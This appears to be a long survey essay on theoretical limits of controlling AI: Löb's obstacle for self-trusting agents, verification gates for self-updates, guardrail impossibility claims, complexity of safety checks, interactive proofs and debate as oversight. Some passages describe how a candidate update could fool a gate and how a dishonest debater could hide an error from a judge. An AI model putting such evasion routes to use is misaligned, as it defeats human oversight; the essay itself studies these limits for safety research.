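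By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only when T proves φ. In symbols, if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case where φ is ⊥, because □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥.

The proof of Löb's theorem needs a self-referential sentence and three facts about provability. The first is that if T proves something, T also proves that it is provable in T. The second is that T proves that its proofs can be chained together, and the third is that T proves the first fact about itself.

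1. Let ψ be a sentence that T proves equivalent to □ψ → φ, or "if this sentence is provable, then φ".
2. If T proves ψ, it proves □ψ → φ. It also proves □ψ, and therefore φ. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so T ⊢ □ψ → □φ.
3. Suppose T ⊢ □φ → φ. Together with step 2, this gives T ⊢ □ψ → φ.
4. But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so T ⊢ ψ, and hence T ⊢ □ψ.
5. Steps 3 and 4 give T ⊢ φ.

In a 2013 paper on "tiling agents", Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described what this means for an agent that acts only on proofs. Let S(b) be the statement that action b is safe. Agent A takes action b only if it has found a proof of S(b) in T. A is deciding whether to build a successor, B, that follows the same rule but has more computing power.

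1. A needs a proof in T that whatever B does will be safe.
2. A can prove that B acts only on proofs, so that if B does b, then □S(b).
3. To conclude that b is safe, A also needs □S(b) → S(b), for every b that B might choose.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions that T already proves safe.
5. So the fact that B acts on proofs in T gives A no general reason to approve B. A would have to check B's possible actions one by one, and the point of building B was to find actions that A had not thought of.

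This is the Löbian obstacle, and it arises even if B is no cleverer than A. Weaver (2013) remarks in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* that a machine in this position can't even affirm that its reasoning was sound before the modification.

James Payor's 2025 post *Working through a small tiling result* shows this exactly in a toy world. A bot must answer whether it wants some chocolate and whether it accepts a given program as its successor. A bot counts as good if it accepts the chocolate and every bot in every chain of accepted successors starting from it does too. Let X be a bot that accepts the chocolate and accepts a successor exactly when T proves that the successor is good.

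If everything T proves is true, X is good. But to prove that X is good, T would have to prove that every provably good bot is good. Let N be a bot that refuses chocolate. T proves that N is not good, so T would also have to prove that it has no proof that N is good. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so by proving that it lacks this proof, T would prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, T can't do that if it is consistent. T therefore can't prove that X is good, so X rejects an exact copy of itself.

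The copy is good, and anyone who assumes that T proves only truths can show this in a few lines. The obstacle makes X too cautious, but it doesn't make any successor of X go wrong. So it limits what a mind can certify using only its own theory, and Ellen needs a stronger result to show that control must eventually fail.

### Ways round the obstacle

One way around Löb's theorem is to have each successor reason in a weaker theory than its predecessor. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, and let each later theory add the axiom that the previous one is right about safety. An agent that reasons in T₁₀ can approve a successor that reasons in T₉, because Löb's theorem doesn't stop a theory from proving that a weaker one is right about safety. But each generation can prove less, and after ten successions the agent reasons in T₀ and can't approve any successor.

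Ten is an arbitrary number, however. An agent that replaced itself every day for a thousand years would need about 365,000 levels, and a theory that far up is easy to write down. This escape could therefore meet the practical standard in *Limits to Control*, which is hundreds of years, but not the theoretical one, which is forever. Weaver reports that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also constructed two infinite chains in which each agent can justify activating the next and no agent's deductive power falls below a fixed level, so even an endless chain is not ruled out.

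Payor changes what the bot has to prove. A bot is new-good if it takes the chocolate and T proves that each successor it accepts is new-good. The bot accepts exactly those successors that T proves new-good. To accept itself, it then has to prove only that whenever it accepts a successor, there is a proof that the successor is new-good, which is its own acceptance rule. The bot can prove this, so it accepts itself. But its proof shows that later proofs will exist, and only someone who trusts T can infer from this that the later bots will take the chocolate. Payor calls the fix brittle. For example, the bot rejects a successor that looks for a proof that a proof exists, although that successor would be harmless if T is sound.

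Another approach is to replace proof with probability, since Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but self-reference can still lead to contradiction. Let L be the sentence "this agent gives L a probability below one half", and suppose the agent knows its own probabilities exactly. If it gives L less than one half, it knows that L is true and should give it 1. If it gives L one half or more, it knows that L is false and should give it 0. In 2013 Paul Christiano and colleagues avoided this contradiction with *probabilistic reflection*, in which an agent knows its own probabilities only to within a margin that can be arbitrarily small but not zero. The agent can then give L exactly one half while remaining unsure whether its probability is slightly lower. No feasible computer could run the full system.

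Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, can run on a computer, though far too slowly to be practical. It treats probabilities of mathematical statements as prices in a betting market and adjusts them so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits at limited risk. In the limit, such a system trusts its future self, so if it learns that it will later give a statement probability p, it gives the statement roughly p now. This trust isn't guaranteed earlier, when the system's beliefs can be almost anything, so it could make a fatal decision before it becomes reliable.

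Another option is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which game theorists and computer scientists use to describe agents, become inconsistent once sentences can refer to themselves. It proposes two replacements. Any replacement has to give up either one of the rules behind Löb's theorem or the principle that is inconsistent with them.

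### Agents with no wish to change

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) treat an agent's future self as another part of its environment, which the agent has to learn to trust as it would a tool or an heir. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) define this trust without mentioning proof. One agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. They ask when an agent that maximises expected utility will trust its later self in this sense.

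An agent that follows *updateless decision theory* does what it would have wanted to commit itself to before it knew its situation. This removes one common reason for an agent to modify itself, which is to bind its later choices in advance. But an updateless agent that chooses each action separately can still have reason to modify itself. Suppose it must choose twice between a red and a green button, and its memory of the first choice is erased before the second. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80 percent chance that its other choice is red, red is worth $4 on average and green only $2. It may therefore press red twice and get $5, when it could get $10 by rewriting itself to choose both actions together.

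Demski and colleagues rule out such cases by assumption, then prove that the agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action to the best ordinary one. Their proof requires the agent to know that its later self will follow the same decision rule, but not which action the rule will pick. The agent's reward must depend on what it does, not on how its code is written. Each modification may change the response to only one observation and may not force further modifications. The agent must not underestimate the value of its future choice, even before it knows what that choice will be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They describe their results as sketches.

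*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens that last condition. If the agent's estimate is wrong by at most ε, self-modification can look better than the best ordinary action by at most ε. Under further conditions, the average error of an agent that keeps learning tends to zero. But a small average error doesn't rule out rare disasters. If the error is 1 in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and zero otherwise, the average over a million rounds is 0.001, but the agent has made a thousand large errors. One version of the result also requires the agent to explore, which is dangerous if some actions can't be undone.

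These theorems give conditions under which an agent has no motive to change itself. An indifferent agent might still change itself, and an agent with a harmful goal would trust itself on the same terms as one with a good goal. Still, the theorems describe agents that can trust a later self without predicting its actions, which Löb's theorem had seemed to make very difficult.

### A gate for every update

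A system could send every proposed update through an automatic gate instead of trusting its successor's reasoning. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no gate that always reaches a verdict can accept all real improvements and nothing else. For any gate, there is a candidate that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if accepted and well if rejected. The same limit applies to a gate that uses coin flips, even if it may be wrong a third of the time, because a program without randomness could check every sequence of flips and return the more likely verdict. Hiding the gate's code may stop a particular attacker, but a candidate that defeats the gate still exists.

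A mind can reject every bad update to itself if it is willing to lose some good ones. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine*, a 2003 design, rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite increases its expected utility. If its axioms are true, it never accepts a bad update, but Moser and colleagues show that a test of this kind fails to accept infinitely many good ones.

By contrast, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) report in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that recent coding agents that edit their own code favour modifications that score well on software engineering benchmarks. Moser and colleagues show that a system can get worse with every update even if a gate perfectly applies a test with a time limit.

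Suppose the first version of a system can solve all ten tasks in a test but takes too long on each, so it scores 0. Each update makes the system fast enough on one more task and makes it fail another completely. After five updates, the score has risen to 5, but the number of tasks the system can solve given enough time has fallen to five. This happens without self-reference or an adversary. Occasional tests with a longer time limit would reveal the loss, so the example is a reason to test better, not a proof that self-improvement must go wrong.

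### The order to disobey

Yampolskiy offers a proof that people can't fully control AI, based on a different kind of self-reference. *On Controllability of AI* distinguishes four types of control by how a self-driving car might respond to the order "Please stop the car!"

| Type of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place |
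| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop |
| Delegated | Doesn't wait for an order, and stops at a gym because the passenger would benefit from exercise |

The proof concerns explicit control and considers an AI that is given the order "Disobey!" If the AI obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to follow the order. Yampolskiy concludes that the AI is uncontrolled either way. He distinguishes this order from one that merely can't be fulfilled, such as "draw a four-sided triangle", because following "Disobey!" forces the AI to break it.

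Despite that difference, the paradox doesn't limit control. An ordinary order divides the things an AI might do into those that comply and those that don't. "Disobey this order" would need the two groups to be the same, which is impossible, so it doesn't specify any behaviour. In Brcic and Yampolskiy's own survey, control means bringing a system into the states that the controller wants. Someone who says "Disobey!" hasn't specified any such states, and so can't fail to reach them. If the AI replies that the order makes no sense and waits for another, its owner can still tell it to stop the car. The paradox rules out a machine that carries out every sentence anyone can phrase as an order, but safety doesn't require such a machine.

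Yampolskiy's argument about the other types is more serious. He says the types in between trade some control for some safety and guarantee neither. Under delegated control people no longer decide anything, and he thinks they would not be safe either, because a superintelligence would force its own values on them or replace them with people who share those values. He argues that its values must differ from ours, since otherwise its advice would be useless. But a doctor who values health exactly as much as her patient does can still help him, because she knows more about medicine. The car on the motorway does show a trade-off between literal obedience and safety. But if the passenger gets out at the first safe place, the car has delayed obeying by perhaps a minute, and it is hard to see why such delays should add up to a loss of control.

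### Two uses of Gödel's theorem

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, extends Gödel's theorem to guardrails, the filters and rules meant to stop an AI from answering forbidden requests. Vassilev starts with a policy that forbids infinitely many prompts and a checker that accepts a statement only with a valid proof, then considers statements of the form "every program that prints the prompt x is longer than n bits".

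There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, so this statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts. A program can search through forbidden prompts and possible proofs until the checker accepts such a statement about some x, and then print x. This program needs about log₂ n bits to store n, plus a fixed amount of other code, so for large n it is shorter than n bits. If it printed x, it would disprove the statement the checker had just accepted. So the checker never accepts any of these statements, although infinitely many are true.

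This is a sound use of an argument by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. But Vassilev's conclusion, that for any policy there are prompts that will evade the guardrails, does not follow. The unprovable truths are about the length of the shortest program that prints a prompt, and a guardrail can block a prompt without using that length. A policy that forbids every prompt containing the word "bomb" forbids infinitely many prompts, so the theorem applies, yet a simple text search catches them all. The search in the proof even requires that a program can list the forbidden prompts.

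A second version of the result covers real systems, which accept only prompts up to a certain length. One case of its proof treats a false statement that the checker fails to verify as if it were an unprovable truth. There are also only finitely many such prompts, so a table with the right verdict for each would in principle be a perfect guardrail. Nobody could build that table, and attackers regularly get past real guardrails. Both facts are evidence that the problem is hard, but Gödel's theorem adds nothing to that evidence.

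Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, keep their claims much closer to what they prove, which is that no system can be accurate, be trusted and have human-level reasoning all at once. A system is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may say "don't know". A group of people *trust* it if they assume it is accurate. It has *human-level reasoning* if it has some chance of solving each problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. An earlier version of the paper used "safe" for accurate and "AGI" for a system with human-level reasoning, which made the result sound broader than it is.

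In the simplest case, the system A always gives an answer when asked whether a program halts. The proof reuses Turing's trick. A program G asks A whether G itself halts, then runs forever if A says that it does and stops otherwise. An accurate A therefore never says that G halts, so G stops, and anyone who trusts A can work this out.

Panigrahy and Sharan extend this to checking whether a program ever enters a harmful state, provided A doesn't enter one itself. They also show that even if A's stated probabilities need only be within 0.25 of the true ones, A must abstain on some program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99.

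The mathematics is correct, but the comparison with people is less fair than it looks. The human proof assumes that A is accurate, and the Löbian obstacle is that A can't in general assume this about itself. Without that assumption, the human has shown only that G halts if A is accurate, which A could also prove. People have similar limits. A program could ask Ann whether it will halt, then run for ever if she says yes and halt otherwise. If Ann is always right, she can't say yes, though her colleagues can see that the program will halt. By the paper's standard, Ann would fall short of human-level reasoning.

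Panigrahy and Sharan say that their result concerns the worst case, that such a system could still solve a vast number of problems, and that they are not arguing for human superiority. The result is fairly mild for control, since a controller can refuse to run G.

They also prove a version with a time limit, where an exhaustive check is always possible in principle. For any limit of t steps, however large, there is a program that does not halt within t steps, and anyone who trusts A can prove this in a few lines. But A itself must output "don't know" unless it runs for almost t steps.

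## Checks that are possible in principle but too costly

Turing's proof applies to programs that can use unlimited memory, but real computers have a fixed amount. If a program runs without outside input on a machine with n bits of memory, the machine has only 2ⁿ possible states. After 2ⁿ steps, a program that hasn't stopped must have returned to an earlier state, so it will repeat the same loop forever. Anyone can find out whether the program ever stops or ever does harm by simulating it for that long.

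Checking a program by trying every possible input may take far too long. Suppose a program always answers within a second and reads only 300 bits of input, about 37 letters of text. It has 2³⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A machine that tried a trillion of them every second would need about 6 × 10⁷⁰ years. More speed hardly helps, because a mind a billion times faster could check inputs only 30 bits longer in the same time. Such a check is intractable unless somebody finds a faster method than trying every input.

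### How to measure hardness

Complexity theory sorts problems by how quickly the computation needed to solve them grows with the input size n. In this table, a "fast" program finishes in a number of steps polynomial in n.

| Class | What it contains | A safety question in the class |
|---|---|---|
| P | Problems that some method solves in polynomial time, such as n³ steps | Does this code contain a forbidden instruction? |
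| NP | Problems where every "yes" has a short proof that is quick to check | Is there an input that makes this fast program do harm? |
| coNP | Problems where every "no" has such a proof | Is this fast program safe on every input? |
| PSPACE | Problems that some method solves with polynomial memory, however long it takes | Will this machine with n bits of memory ever reach a forbidden state? |

P lies inside the other three classes, and PSPACE contains them all. The last question in the table shows how a problem can need little memory but a lot of time. If the machine has 300 bits of memory, a checker can simulate it with about 600 bits, enough to store the current state and a count of the steps, but it may have to simulate 2³⁰⁰ steps.

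A problem is *hard* for a class if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for everything in the class. It is *complete* if it also belongs to the class. The best-known NP-complete problem is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of variables can each be set to true or false so that every condition in a set, such as "a or b or not c", holds. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, in which case no polynomial-time method solves every case of 3-SAT.

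Any 3-SAT problem translates into a question about a neural network. In a common type of network, each unit applies a function R to the weighted sum of its inputs, where R(x) is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the condition "a or b or not c" becomes 1 − R(c − a − b), which is 0 when a and b are false and c is true, and 1 otherwise. To combine k conditions, the network adds their results, subtracts k − 1 and applies R again, so its output is 1 if all the conditions hold and 0 if any fails.

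If an output of 1 means a harmful action, finding out whether a network can ever take one is NP-hard, and confirming that it never will is coNP-hard.

### Infallible, complete and tractable

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Jose Gumbau Mezquita argues that no safety checker for a general AI can be infallible, complete and tractable at once. An infallible checker never clears an unsafe system, a complete one clears every safe system, and a tractable one runs in polynomial time.

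If the AI runs in one fixed, finite environment, exhaustive search gives the right answer, and the only obstacle is the computation required. Gumbau argues that safety rules for an AI that keeps rewriting itself need a language that can describe loops that overwrite their own earlier results. On finite ordered structures, that language can express exactly the problems in PSPACE, so checking such rules is PSPACE-hard in the worst case.

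Gumbau adds that if P and PSPACE differ, some rules have no sub-exponential check. This needs a stronger assumption, because a difference between P and PSPACE would rule out only polynomial-time checks. It would still allow a check that takes n to the power log₂ n steps. For n = 300, that is about 2 × 10²⁰ steps, compared with about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for a check that takes 2ⁿ steps.

The problem becomes undecidable again if a single certificate has to cover finite machines of every size. A search through ever larger machines will eventually find one that breaks the rules if one exists, but otherwise never ends. Logicians call problems of this kind *co-RE*. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that this one is co-RE-complete, which makes it as hard as confirming that a program will run forever. For any program, one can write a description of a finite table that lists the program's steps and ends with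 a halt, so some finite table fits the description if and only if the program halts.

Gumbau thinks a general AI needs this universal certificate, because self-modification could turn it into any finite system. But there are only finitely many machines with, say, up to 10³⁰ bits of memory, so a limit on hardware makes the question decidable. Even without such a limit, a proof about one particular design may cover machines of every size.

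The paper also applies Rice's theorem to self-modification. If a way of rewriting programs can make some safe programs unsafe, then under further conditions no procedure can determine, for every program, whether the next rewrite will preserve its safety status. Gumbau concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can be certified as permanently safe. This doesn't follow, because the robot arm behind an intact speed filter can keep changing its behaviour forever without exceeding the limit. Gumbau accepts that the theorem no longer applies if designers restrict the permitted rewrites, though this limits self-improvement somewhat.

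A checker can still have any two of the three properties. Exhaustive search on a finite machine lacks tractability, and a checker that may answer "don't know" lacks completeness. Gumbau uses chess to show how long exhaustive search can take. Chess has about 10⁴⁴ positions, so a computer that examined 10¹⁸ per second would need about 3 × 10¹⁸ years. But computers have worked out perfect play for positions with seven pieces or fewer, and proving that a program makes only legal moves doesn't require such a search.

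Testing is fallible. Gumbau proves that for any finite list of test inputs, some system behaves well on exactly those inputs, and so passes, but behaves badly on all others. The proof assumes that the list is fixed before the system is built. If the tester instead picks 500 inputs at random afterwards, a system that fails on 1 percent of inputs has less than a 1 percent chance of passing. But a system that fails on only one of 2³⁰⁰ inputs will almost certainly pass.

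### The Alignment Trap

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) goes further and calls the safety of machine learning a logical contradiction. People use machine learning because they can't list all the rules of good behaviour, but Yao thinks the examples needed to teach those rules could only come from a complete list. This assumes that a learner can't extend a rule to cases nobody listed, yet children extend rules this way whenever they form a correct sentence they have never heard.

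The mathematical part assumes that the AI is flexible enough to compute any yes-or-no function of m input bits, that it counts as safe only if no input leads to catastrophe, that a higher error rate never means a lower risk, and that society tolerates less error as AI becomes more capable.

From the first two assumptions, Yao proves that checking safety is coNP-complete, essentially because the AI could contain any logical formula. The result is correct for perfect safety. Yao extends it only to error rates below 2⁻ᵐ, because a system that fails on a single input already has an error rate of 2⁻ᵐ.

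Yao expects society to demand an error rate of at most one in a billion, and claims that for any sufficiently complex system this falls "squarely within this intractable region". Greater complexity actually moves that rate out of the region, because the theorem covers only error rates below about 2⁻ᵐ, which shrinks as the number of input bits, m, grows. This limit is above one in a billion only for systems with at most 29 input bits, and a laptop can try all the inputs of such a system, of which there are at most about 540 million. For 300 bits, the limit is about 5 × 10⁻⁹¹. Detecting an error rate of one in a billion takes many tests but is not intractable. A system that fails that often has less than a 1 percent chance of passing five billion random tests, whatever the number of input bits.

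Another of Yao's theorems is that the robustly safe settings of a network's weights have zero volume among all possible settings, so training would almost surely miss them. The proof relies on the idea that an arbitrarily small change in the weights can always make a safe network unsafe. That is false for a network whose outputs stay well below the harmful level. Take the network R(wx), with x between 0 and 1, and suppose that outputs above 10 are harmful. With w = 5, the output never exceeds 5, so a small change in w cannot make the network unsafe. Yao's own experiment also counts against the theorem. Of 50,000 random linear policies, 186 (0.372 percent) met the safety threshold, but if the safe settings had zero volume, almost certainly none would have.

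The remaining results depend mostly on their premises. Yao calculates that an AI needs about 1/p real examples to learn about a disaster with probability p, but simulated examples can also teach, as when pilots learn to handle engine failures in simulators. Yao also states that safety rules contain more information than any feasible network can store, but measures neither quantity. Only a short informal argument supports the claim that training for capability generally works against safety. One calculation puts safe behaviour at one possibility in 65,536 for a system with four input bits, but it assumes that exactly one of the possible functions is safe.

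### Whom the hardness results bind

If P and NP differ, no mind that works in polynomial time, including any superintelligence, can solve every case of an NP-hard problem. No one has proved that they differ, and even if they do, such a mind could still solve most cases, or every case that matters in practice. Chip designers routinely use software that solves 3-SAT problems with many thousands of variables.

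Yao objects that averages aren't reassuring when the system is a powerful optimiser, because it will look for the rare inputs that lead to disaster. This is a good reason to require safety on every input. But the "worst case" in a hardness theorem is the system that is hardest to check, not the worst input to a given system. Searching for dangerous inputs doesn't make an AI hard to check. The AI also has to solve the same search problem as its checker, unless it knows something about the system that the checker doesn't.

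The worry is more justified when someone can deliberately choose the hard case. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, 2025) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient filter for some language models can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. As with undecidable programs, developers can respond by choosing designs that are easy to check or by limiting what the model can do.

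### Conjectures that fell and conjectures that held

Nobody has published a proof that P and NP differ, or that they are equal, and mathematicians have proved that three barriers rule out whole families of possible proofs. Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, described a public attempt by a fleet of AI agents, which had produced 457 computer-checked lemmas in about twenty hours without settling the question. Three days later, Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, reported rumours of unpublished results that would threaten encryption. Rumours are poor evidence, but a practical fast method for NP-complete problems would make the checks in the NP and coNP rows of the table feasible, and would break the cryptography that Ball's result relies on.

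In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted a related conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis, which stated that every method for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2 to the power cn steps, for some fixed c above zero. According to computer scientist Lance Fortnow's post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the new method reduces the exponent to roughly n log log n divided by the square root of log n, which grows more slowly than n. A month later, Cook (2026) reported a simpler proof in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

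3-SAT is therefore NP-complete and solvable in sub-exponential time, although P and NP may still differ. Gumbau overlooked the same possibility for PSPACE in making the stronger claim. Results that depended on the hypothesis have lost their support, but Fortnow points out that they may still be true. The new method does not speed up some other NP problems, such as finding the shortest route through n cities, for which the best algorithms still take about 2ⁿ steps.

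It doesn't make any real check faster either. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the algorithm is no better than exhaustive search until the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. The observable universe has fewer than 2²⁶⁶ atoms. Earlier that October, as Scott Aaronson described in "The Mathocalypse", OpenAI had published an AI-generated algorithm that multiplies n-digit numbers in very slightly fewer than n log n steps, which experts had widely believed to be impossible. So a limit that experts have trusted for decades can turn out to be wrong, whether or not the error has any practical effect.

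AI has also confirmed that some problems are hard. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that in November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each proved an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture that P and NP differ. The proofs concern the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers. They show that no circuit of additions and multiplications can compute it with a polynomial number of operations, except possibly in number systems where 1 + 1 = 0.

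Settling for a rough answer doesn't always help either. An OpenAI model proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which Aaronson (2026) covers at length in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*. The conjecture states that even when some solution satisfies 99 percent of a set of simple equations, it is NP-hard to find one that satisfies even 1 percent. Aaronson's *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* reports that another OpenAI model had proved in August that it is hard even to approximate the distance from a point to the nearest point of a regular grid in many dimensions.

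### How a weak checker can verify a strong prover

The hardness results concern a checker that works alone. For a large class of claims, help from a more powerful system makes a difference, even if that system is untrusted. In an *interactive proof*, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier that a claim is true. The verifier has only polynomial time, but by picking random numbers it can catch almost every lie. Gumbau's argument that help from other AIs would change nothing is therefore wrong for these claims. It assumes that a supervisor weaker than the system it checks sees too little, and that an equally strong one needs a supervisor itself.

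As a small example of a method called *sum-check*, suppose a machine has three input bits, x, y and z, and does harm when z is 1 and at least one of x and y is 1. The polynomial h = (x + y − xy)z equals 1 for harmful inputs and 0 for the others, so its sum over all eight inputs is the number of harmful ones. The prover claims that this number is 3.

All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 101, so 102 counts as 1 and −1 counts as 100. In each round the prover sends a formula in one variable. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the current claim, then substitutes a random number for the variable to get the next claim.

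| Round | Formula from the prover | Verifier's check | Random choice | Next claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x + 1 (h summed over y and z) | 1 + 2 = 3 | x = 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 − 4y (h summed over z, with x = 5) | 5 + 1 = 6 | y = 7 | −23, or 78 |
| 3 | 78z (h with x = 5 and y = 7) | 0 + 78 = 78 | z = 10 | 780, or 73 |

At the end, the verifier computes h at the random point itself and gets (5 + 7 − 35) × 10 = −230, which also leaves a remainder of 73, so it accepts the claim.

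If a dishonest prover claims that there are no harmful inputs, the values of its first formula at 0 and 1 must add up to 0, so it can't send x + 1. It might send 1 − 2x instead. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, and these two meet at x = 0. If the verifier picks x = 5, the prover must now claim that the remaining sum is −9, or 92, when it is really 6. The prover has to defend this new false claim in the next round, and the verifier exposes the last false claim by calculating h. The chance that the prover escapes detection is at most 3 in 101.

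Trying all eight inputs would be easier here, but with 300 input bits the verifier needs 300 rounds instead of 2³⁰⁰ trials. If the polynomial is as simple in each variable as this one, and the verifier uses a prime near 2 × 10¹⁸ instead of 101, a lie succeeds less than once in a thousand trillion attempts.

Carsten Lund, Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan developed this method, and in 1990 Adi Shamir used it to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems for which a prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier in this way. So a strong enough prover could convince a weak checker of the result of any PSPACE check, including those that may take too much computation for the checker alone. The weak supervisors in Gumbau's proof look only at behaviour on a fixed set of inputs, whereas the sum-check verifier has the formula for h and picks random points after the prover has committed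 to an answer. The verifier is also, like a proof checker, simple enough not to need an endless series of supervisors.

The theorem lets a verifier check a claim with little computation, but proving the claim can still take a great deal. The prover in the 300-bit example may have to add up 2³⁰⁰ values, which no physical machine could do without a shortcut. A superintelligence could use the method only for claims it could establish itself. The verifier also needs an exact formula for harm, and nobody has one for a machine that acts in the world.

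### Debate

In AI safety via debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AIs argue about an answer before a human judge. Each points out flaws in the other's case until they reach a question simple enough for the judge to settle. The original result assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power. Without that assumption, as Beth Barnes described in 2020, a dishonest debater can build a long argument containing an error that an equally capable opponent may be unable to find.

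Later theorems avoid this problem for narrower classes of questions. *Doubly-efficient debate* (2024) works for debaters with limited computing power, but only on a restricted set of problems. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) covers more problems, provided that the argument doesn't depend too delicately on any of its parts. Its guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the method can still fail on a few.

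*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee for each individual question. In its example, a claim is true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 of them do. If the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so at least 17 of her 66 are wrong, and her opponent Bob has about a one in four chance of finding an error by picking one at random. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single error could overturn it, and Bob might have to check all 50. The rules therefore let Bob object that her argument is too sensitive, in which case she loses.

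Debates continue through several levels because the claim about each paper may rest on further claims. If Bob has a one in four chance of success at each of five levels, he catches a lie in about one debate out of 1,024, so the chance that 5,000 debates would all miss it is less than 1 percent. Checking every branch, with 99 at each level, would take about 9.5 billion judgments. Under these rules, honesty is each side's best strategy, whatever the other does.

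Li and colleagues also prove that the number of judgments must grow in the same way, here as four to the power of the depth, for any set of rules that uses human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers. At 30 levels, that is about 10¹⁸ judgments.

The judge may need to read very little of each debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove that if a circuit with s logic gates can compute the answer, the judge can reach the right verdict after reading at most log₂ s + 3 bits of the transcript. For a trillion gates, that is about 43 bits.

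A claim such as "this plan will do no harm" fits Li's rules badly. Suppose it rests on 1,000 smaller claims, each that one possible effect is harmless. If just one is false, the whole claim is false, so the argument is as sensitive as it could be, and checking one at random would find the error only one time in 1,000. Bob can still win if he knows which effect is dangerous, but the rules are meant to protect the judge even when Bob doesn't know. Engineers could make the argument less sensitive by building in safety margins and backups, so that one mistaken claim would no longer lead to disaster.

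All these debate theorems treat human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers questions, and define the correct verdict as whatever follows from its answers. If people would wrongly judge a new chemical harmless, two honest debaters who follow the rules perfectly will still lead the judge to approve it.

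## Limits of sensing and actuation that bind every controller

Unlimited computing power would remove every problem in the previous section that comes from the amount of computation required. But a controller would still have to learn about the world through sensors and change it through actuators, such as heaters, valves or orders to staff. Limits on these channels hold however intelligent the controller is. *Limits to Control* defines a fundamental limit as one that comes from "the physics or information signalling of the system itself", not from practical obstacles, and these limits fit that definition. Some of them make control impossible, but most only mean that the controller needs enough sensors, bits, time or energy.

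### States out of reach or out of sight

Around 1960, the engineer Rudolf Kalman gave exact conditions for when a system's sensors and actuators are sufficient. A system is *controllable* if inputs can move it from any state to any other. It is *observable* if the inputs and sensor readings over some period are enough to work out its state.

Suppose one pump always adds equal amounts of water to two tanks, and one sensor reads their total. If the tanks don't leak and one starts 3 units fuller than the other, it will stay 3 units fuller whatever the pump does. The readings will never show the difference. No mind limited to this pump and this sensor could correct the difference or even notice it.

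Now suppose both tanks leak, so that in each step the first keeps half its water and the second keeps 80 percent. If the pump puts 10 units into each empty tank and then rests, they hold 5 and 8 units a step later. A pump that can also remove water can therefore produce any pair of levels with two inputs in a row. Two readings of the total are now also enough to work out the level in each tank. If the total is 10 and then 6.5 a step later with the pump off, each tank must have held 5 units at the first reading.

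Kalman's test covers any number n of quantities. If the state changes from x to Ax + Bu when the input is u, the system is controllable exactly when the columns of B, AB and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B span all n dimensions. For the leaking tanks, B is (1, 1) and AB is (0.5, 0.8), which point in different directions and so span both dimensions. One actuator can therefore be enough for two quantities, and sometimes for thousands, so having fewer actuators than quantities doesn't make control impossible. But a controller that can reach a state can't always hold it there. To hold the tanks at 5 and 8, the pump would have to add 2.5 units to one and 1.6 to the other at every step, but it always adds the same amount to both.

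A second pump would remove the limit in the first example, but even without one the limit may be harmless. If both tanks lose 20 percent of their water per step, a difference of 3 units between them shrinks to about 0.3 in ten steps. Engineers call a system *stabilisable* if everything its actuators can't affect decays to zero on its own. Control is impossible only if something the actuators can't affect persists or grows, and does harm.

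Channels can also fail. Chin and colleagues give the example of Air France Flight 447, where ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors and the crew lost control of the aircraft. Control also requires backup sensors of a different type.

### Requisite variety

The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby published his law of requisite variety in 1956. It limits how far a controller can narrow down the outcome by seeing a disturbance and picking a response. For example, a controller might face eight possible disturbances and have two responses, A and B.

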